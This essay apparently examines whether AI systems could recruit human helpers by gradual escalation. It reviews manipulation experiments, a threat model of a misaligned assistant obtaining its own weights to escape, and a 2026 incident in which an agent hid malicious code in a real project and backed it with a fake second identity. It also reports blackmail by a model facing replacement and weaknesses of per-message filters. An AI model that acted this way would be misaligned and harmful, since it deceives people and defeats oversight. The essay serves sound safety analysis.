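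A smaller trial had a similar result. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical problems, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to deal with criticism at work. Each problem had one good solution and three harmful ones. Participants discussed the problems with one of three versions of GPT-4o. The first was neutral, the second had a hidden goal of steering them towards one harmful option, and the third had the same goal plus a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature.

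| Version of GPT-4o | Switched to a harmful purchase | Switched to a harmful way of coping |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The neutral figure for purchases is 35.8% in the paper's abstract, which leaves a smaller gap. The scenario was imaginary and the harm would have fallen on the person choosing, so the trial doesn't show that the agents could have persuaded anyone to hurt somebody else.

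The list of strategies had no detectable additional effect, but it may have made people warier. In the purchasing conversations, 28.9% of people who talked to the agent with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the agent that had only the goal. Many foot-in-the-door experiments avoid this suspicion by having a different person make the larger request. A chatbot that keeps asking for slightly bigger favours does not have this protection unless another chatbot takes over.

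Technique may still matter despite these two sets of results. Sabour and colleagues had about 40 people for each combination of agent and type of problem, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit. They also pooled all the strategies, which could have hidden a useful one among others that did nothing or put people off. The agent with only a goal had information about the participant's personality traits and was instructed to think about their beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before each reply, so it was not very simple either.

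A capable model with a goal may also arrive at these techniques on its own. Gemini used some manipulative tactics without being told to, and the human writing used to train models presumably includes plenty about salespeople and confidence tricksters. If that is why the extra instructions made so little difference, a model whose goal was to obtain a large favour might start by asking for a small one without anybody suggesting it. An experiment could measure how much this helps by forbidding one version of the model to build up to its request, but none of these trials included that comparison.

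## Whether an AI system could build complicity by slow escalation

Nobody seems to have tested the whole process of an AI system drawing people into a harmful project step by step, so the case that it could happen rests on argument. The most detailed version is in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025), which describes a hypothetical company that builds AI systems and uses its newest one as an assistant to its staff. The system is misaligned, meaning it pursues a goal its developers and users don't share, and it needs an employee's help to escape the company's restrictions.

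In their slow scenario, the system does useful safety research until people trust it, then asks for wider access to speed up the work. When researchers hesitate to switch off monitoring, it points to its good record. Eventually it asks for its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, supposedly to test them for vulnerabilities. It can then copy itself somewhere the company doesn't control. The researchers resemble the clerk in April more than the clerk in December, because they think throughout that they are doing good work.

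An appendix to the paper lists 38 manipulation techniques, three of which use staged requests. One is securing "small initial agreements that lead to larger commitments". But the list only describes the techniques, and most of the paper's evidence is about persuading people in a single conversation.

Other writers expect slow recruitment on a much larger scale. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a blog post, considers an AI system that can shape beliefs but can't safely seize power. It argues that the system would first build broad public support, always choosing the step that adds supporters with the least risk of backlash. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a system seeking power could choose human proxies and help them take over a country. Neither is quite gradual entrapment, since the first system wins over the public and the second helps people who presumably want power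 already.

The goal could also come from a human criminal who uses an AI system to recruit people. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, covers both possibilities, but expects the system to hire people through online labour platforms and hide the plan from them, which doesn't require drawing them in by small steps.

### The argument in premises

The case for slow escalation needs five claims:

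1. Leading people up to a harmful act by small requests makes them more likely to do it.
2. This still works when a machine makes the requests, and makes them only in writing.
3. An AI system can keep up a campaign for weeks or months.
4. Nobody notices in time to stop it.
5. Small steps get more help, or safer help, than simpler methods would.

If the first four are true, an AI system could build complicity this way. It would have a good reason to do so only if the fifth is also true.

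The evidence that gradual escalation leads people into harmful acts is weak. Staged requests work fairly well for charity, but people gave a 150-volt shock about as readily when asked outright as when led up to it in steps, and committing one wrong did not, on average, make people more likely to commit another. However, an AI system that doesn't require any particular person's help may need the steps only to find people who were already willing.

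The evidence on requests made by machines is better. People obeyed a robot in the shock experiment, and chatbots have persuaded people to sign petitions and give money. These findings don't show that a chatbot can gradually lead people into harming others. But people's reluctance to take orders from a machine would matter less if they didn't know they were dealing with one.

### An agent that pressed a software maintainer

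In July 2026 an AI agent ran a deceptive campaign against real people while pretending to be human. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had set agents a cyber security challenge on simulated networks and ran it 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, used in 43 runs, took 17 of the 19 actions, and most came from a single agent.

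That agent wrongly concluded that a real open-source project was connected to the exercise. It offered the project a change that fixed a real bug but also contained hidden malicious code. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), a student, Sinan Can Demir, publicly warned the project's maintainer. The agent edited the change to make it look harmless and argued with him. It then used a second invented identity, supposedly a user of the software, to say that the code was fine. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the first account thanked the second for its independent verification.

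Demir didn't realise he was arguing with an AI agent, and he began to doubt himself after reading replies from both accounts. He ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer refused the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

This was deception under pressure, not slow escalation. The agent asked from the start for the maintainer to accept the change, and hid the harmful part inside that change. When people objected, it pushed harder for the same thing. If it had succeeded, the maintainer would have been tricked and would have had no reason to protect anyone. Gradual recruitment would have started with smaller requests and required the maintainer to keep helping after he understood what he was helping with.

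In mid-2025 Dassanayake and colleagues thought that models probably couldn't sustain a campaign in the real world. A year later the agent in this incident kept going for 34 hours, replaced its malicious code each time people caught it, and considered taking on a new identity. That is still far shorter than the clerk's eight months. But one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. So a long campaign may not need one agent to run for months if each can continue where another stopped.

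Demir spotted the code, and an alarm went off at AISI when the agent used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. However, AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

The test conditions limit what anyone can conclude about ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. A mistake in the instructions for some runs also led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The agent had no instructions for or against deceiving people.

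Another agent responded similarly to a refusal. Krook says it published a "personalized hit piece" on a coder who had rejected its code. The coder thought it was trying to shame him into accepting the code. A patient recruiter would more likely have come back with something easier to accept.

### Whether people notice a slow change

Someone who can spot malicious code may still miss a gradual change in their own standards. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgement and four with a neutral one. The first chatbot moved their judgements in the intended direction, whether stricter or more lenient, and the shift was larger two weeks later. Participants did not realise that one chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they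 rated the two as equally convincing.

This is some of the best evidence that an AI system could change people's standards without their noticing. The shifts were large, at least 0.7 standard deviations, but the sample was small and nobody had to act on the new standards. The effect also didn't extend to participants' views on punishment. People can be more alert when a chatbot is pushing them towards a particular choice. When Sabour's most heavily instructed agent steered people towards a purchase, more than a quarter of them mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

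A helper may also notice each request without noticing where the requests are leading. Dassanayake and colleagues think slow manipulation could likewise evade monitoring, because it looks like ordinary assistance and no single message stands out. Their example of a system asking for wider access to speed up research is realistic in this respect, since honest systems and colleagues also ask for that.

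### What a machine recruiter gains and loses

An AI system doesn't get tired or bored, so it can wait two months between requests. If it has a memory of past conversations, it can also remind the clerk of the exact favour from April when asking for the one in June. Dassanayake and colleagues point out that a system could collect personal information during routine work and use it to tailor its requests. If it knows the clerk worries about redundancies, it could present a false figure to the clerk as a way to save jobs, and to a more ambitious colleague as a way to show initiative.

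Unlike a single manager, an AI system can run many copies of itself at once. The copies can vouch for one another, as the two invented software users did. They can also take turns, so that the copy that got a small favour isn't the one that comes straight back for a bigger one. People were less likely to agree when the same human requester made both requests in quick succession.

An AI system's main disadvantage is that refusing it is less awkward than refusing someone face to face. In the earlier model of procrastination, the clerk put off refusing the manager for as long as the next falsification was smaller than 10. If closing a chat window is only a tenth as awkward, the limit falls to 1, and the clerk refuses the first request. The numbers are invented, but they show why a recruiter that relies on embarrassment does badly when it can cause little of it. The disadvantage would be smaller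 for a system that has become a valued colleague or that passes for a human one.

A chatbot's requests also leave a written record. Betty Vinson's finance chief reassured her in a meeting, but someone a chatbot is drawing into wrongdoing can scroll up and read the whole sequence of requests, and so can an auditor or the company that runs the chatbot. People rarely reread months of messages, but an investigator would, and software can review every conversation at once.

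The record of the helper's actions can also give the system leverage over them. Dassanayake and colleagues cite a test that gave Claude Opus 4 compromising information in simulated scenarios where it faced replacement, and the model attempted blackmail in 84% of them. A system that escalated its requests slowly could lead someone to create such material, so the system wouldn't have to find it.

How well this works depends on what the system or its operator would lose if the helper reported it. A misaligned assistant inside a company could lose its access to staff, so each side could do harm by reporting the other, as with the manager and the clerk. A criminal who runs a chatbot through throwaway accounts would lose very little, so the helper has much more to fear from exposure, as with people whom handlers recruit over messaging apps.

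### Ten steps and 10,000 people

Every extra step gives people another chance to leave. If 90% of those who reach each step agree to it, the share left after ten steps is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The result is very sensitive to the rate:

| Agree at each step | Left after ten steps |
|---|---|
| 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 63% | 1% |

Whether 35% is a good result for the recruiter depends on how many people would agree if asked outright. If the request is to sign a false bank document, that might be only one in 50, and 35% would be a very good result. If 40% would have signed anyway, the recruiter has spent months getting fewer helpers than a direct request would have produced.

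Small gains in persuasiveness could also matter. In the table, raising agreement at each step from 90% to 95% increases the share of people who finish from 35% to 60%. But real steps are not equally hard to accept. If 90% of people continue at each of nine steps, but only 30% continue at one clear stopping point, under 12% finish. An AI system that is slightly more persuasive at the easy steps gains little if most people still leave at the hard one.

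Suppose a system approaches 10,000 people, 1% stay to the end, and 2% of the rest report it. It gets 100 helpers, but 198 of the other 9,900 people report it. Most of those who leave early have done nothing serious, so they have little to fear from reporting.

The reports are more likely to stop the campaign if they all concern one company's chatbot, because the company then has 198 chances to spot the pattern. If they are spread across dozens of police forces, banks and websites, each may see what looks like one more scam. The helpers might also talk. If each has a 1% chance of doing so during the following year, the chance that all 100 stay silent is about 37%.

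A system that needs only one helper can approach people one at a time and stop when it succeeds. Each approach has a 1% chance of producing a helper and a 1.98% chance of producing a report (2% of the 99% who leave), so the system finds a helper before anyone reports it about one time in three. If only one in 500 of those who leave reports it, the system finds a helper first about five times in six. Uninvolved people's willingness to report therefore matters a great deal, and it is easier to change than anyone's susceptibility to small requests.

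Approaching thousands of people also helps least when only a few can provide what the system needs. Suppose 200 employees have access to a model's weights. At the same rates, the system could expect two helpers and about four reports, probably all to the same security team.

### Simpler ways to get help

A recruiter who splits a task so that no helper sees the whole doesn't have to change anyone gradually. Krook gives the example of a bank robbery in which an AI agent hires one person to rent a van and another to drive it somewhere. Each job is lawful and looks innocent, so neither person has a reason to refuse. The law treats someone used in this way as an "innocent agent". Krook cites an English case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she unknowingly handed it to their child, who died. Only the husband was guilty of murder.

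Splitting a task produces dupes, who help without knowing what the whole task is. They have no guilty secret to keep, so they can go to the police as soon as they learn the truth, but they may know too little to be of much use. Someone may also still have to do a part that is plainly wrong, such as taking the money in a bank robbery, even if the person who hires the van knows nothing about the plan.

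Paying people is even simpler, and AI agents can already offer to do so on RentAHuman, a website where software agents can post jobs for people. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 offers visible there on 20 February 2026. At least 99 came through channels built for software, although a person may have been behind some of them. The median pay was $25. Most offers were harmless, but some were for creating email accounts in bulk, or for impersonating someone in job interviews at $60 an hour.

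Workers on the site can't tell who is hiring them. The site labelled 300 of the 303 offers as posted by a human, including all 99 that had come through a software channel. One automated service asked people to phone a particular organisation and send the answers to a computer. Mehta and Deshkumar note that a worker doing this may think they are gathering harmless information while taking part in a deception.

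The study shows that a recruiter can advertise a dishonest task openly and find people interested, since the typical offer on the site attracted 29 applications. Such a recruiter has little need to build up to the request gradually. But the study doesn't show that AI agents are good at getting people to do wrong, since by its count workers filled only 0.8% of the available places. It also recorded offers at a single moment, so it couldn't have detected a requester who came back to the same worker with a worse job.

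A paid worker can be a dupe or an accomplice, depending on how much the job reveals. Someone paid to photograph a building may suspect nothing, but someone paid to impersonate another person in a job interview knows that they are deceiving an employer. The money and their own liability both give them reason to keep quiet. Krook thinks that a worker who suspects a crime and chooses not to ask may also be liable, through wilful ignorance.

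The remaining alternative is to find people who already want to help. According to Gizmodo, a paper prepared for Britain's AI Safety Summit suggested that "AI sympathizers" might give a system the goal of preserving itself. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest that a system might also convince employees that it deserves moral concern and that its restrictions are therefore wrong. These employees might help it in good faith, but because they believe they are right, they might also argue their case openly and reveal the plan.

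| Method | What it produces | Why the helper might stay silent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the task | dupes | they don't know there is anything to report | someone may have to do the openly wrong part |
| Plain payment | dupes or accomplices | money, and liability if they knew | payments leave a trail |
| Finding the willing | accomplices | shared aims and liability | searching for them risks reports |
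| Slow escalation | dupes who may become accomplices | their own past acts | it takes time and loses people at every step |

For most harmful projects, one of the simpler methods would probably work. Slow escalation makes more sense when a particular person has to keep doing something openly wrong and would refuse if asked outright. Examples are a clerk whose signature the bank trusts and an employee who can switch off a company's monitoring, since a recruiter can't easily replace either of them with a stranger paid $25.

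A recruiter can also combine these methods. The handlers of the messaging-app recruits paid them for each task and also gained leverage over them from evidence of earlier tasks. An AI system could split a task among people who don't know its purpose, then give the more revealing work to those who ask no questions. Much of what looked like slow escalation from the outside would be the selection of people who were already unlikely to ask questions.

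An AI recruiter could also leave its helpers in an unusually bad legal position. In one of Krook's scenarios, a user asks an agent to make money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme on its own. The user and the developer didn't intend a crime, and current law can't convict software. A hired worker who knew what was going on may be the only person a court can punish. That worker has nobody higher up to testify against, and so has less to offer prosecutors in return for leniency.

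### Safeguards

A filter that scores each message separately is a poor defence against harm that builds up in small steps. If it rates the harm of every request from 0 to 10 and blocks anything above 5, ten requests that score 4 all get through, although together they come to 40. The clerk makes the same mistake by comparing each request only with the last.

*HRGuard* (2026) describes a safeguard that instead adds up the risk across a conversation. Its developers tested it on 1,000 five-turn benchmark dialogues in which one person tries to manipulate another with an AI system's help. With the safeguard, the AI model went along with manipulators less often and still intervened to protect their targets. But a sequence like the clerk's would be much longer than five turns, and the developers say that longer interactions still need testing. The safeguard also needs access to the entire sequence,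 which it wouldn't have if the recruiter switched accounts or services halfway through.

For companies that use their own systems internally, Dassanayake and colleagues propose several measures:

- A second AI system reads conversations with staff and flags possible manipulation.
- Another rewrites messages to remove emotional or rhetorical pressure.
- Another questions important claims before they reach an employee.
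- A weaker, trusted system deletes personal details from the main system's memory.
- Staff learn to recognise manipulation, report it, and discuss with colleagues any request for more access.

When the paper appeared, nobody had shown that these measures work. Deleting personal details looks useful against slow escalation, because a system that can't remember whom it is dealing with can't easily build on past favours or use them as blackmail. But deleting them would also make the system less helpful, since an assistant needs to remember some of what people have told it. Rewriting messages would help less, because a request like "please extend my access until Friday" is just as effective in plain language.

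The paper also recommends that companies make a separate argument about manipulation in their safety cases, the structured justifications for deploying a system. For example, a company might show with 99% confidence that a model succeeds in manipulating people less than 0.1% of the time on a given task. If the model never succeeded, this would take about 4,600 attempts on people, because a model with a 0.1% success rate would have about a 1% chance of failing that many times in a row. A company could perhaps test that many ten-minute conversations, but hardly that many eight-month campaigns, so a model might pass every practical test without anyone learning whether it can entrap people slowly.

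Labour platforms could screen offers before workers see them. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple rules on the RentAHuman data, such as flagging offers that mention account creation or that move the conversation to another app. Together these flagged 52 offers, with one false alarm. But they tested the rules on offers they had already classified, so the rules might do worse on new ones. The rules would also miss a crime split into jobs that each look innocent.

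Since its own incident, AISI has been tightening its agents' internet access and introducing monitoring that can block actions as they happen. These changes address what went wrong. The alarm in July responded to unusual network traffic, so it would probably have missed an agent that used an approved chat service to ask one employee for slightly larger favours each month. A better check in that case would be to require approval for any increase in an AI system's access from someone who hasn't been working with it, because that person can look at the total without having agreed to the earlier steps.

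More reports would also help, but the law could easily discourage them. Krook suggests holding users and hired workers strictly liable for commonly known risks, without requiring proof of intent. This might make people more careful about accepting odd jobs from strangers, but it would also give an innocent worker who later discovers the truth a reason to stay silent. The recruiter would then have a hold over the worker that would otherwise have taken many steps to create. Exempting workers who report promptly would avoid most of that problem.
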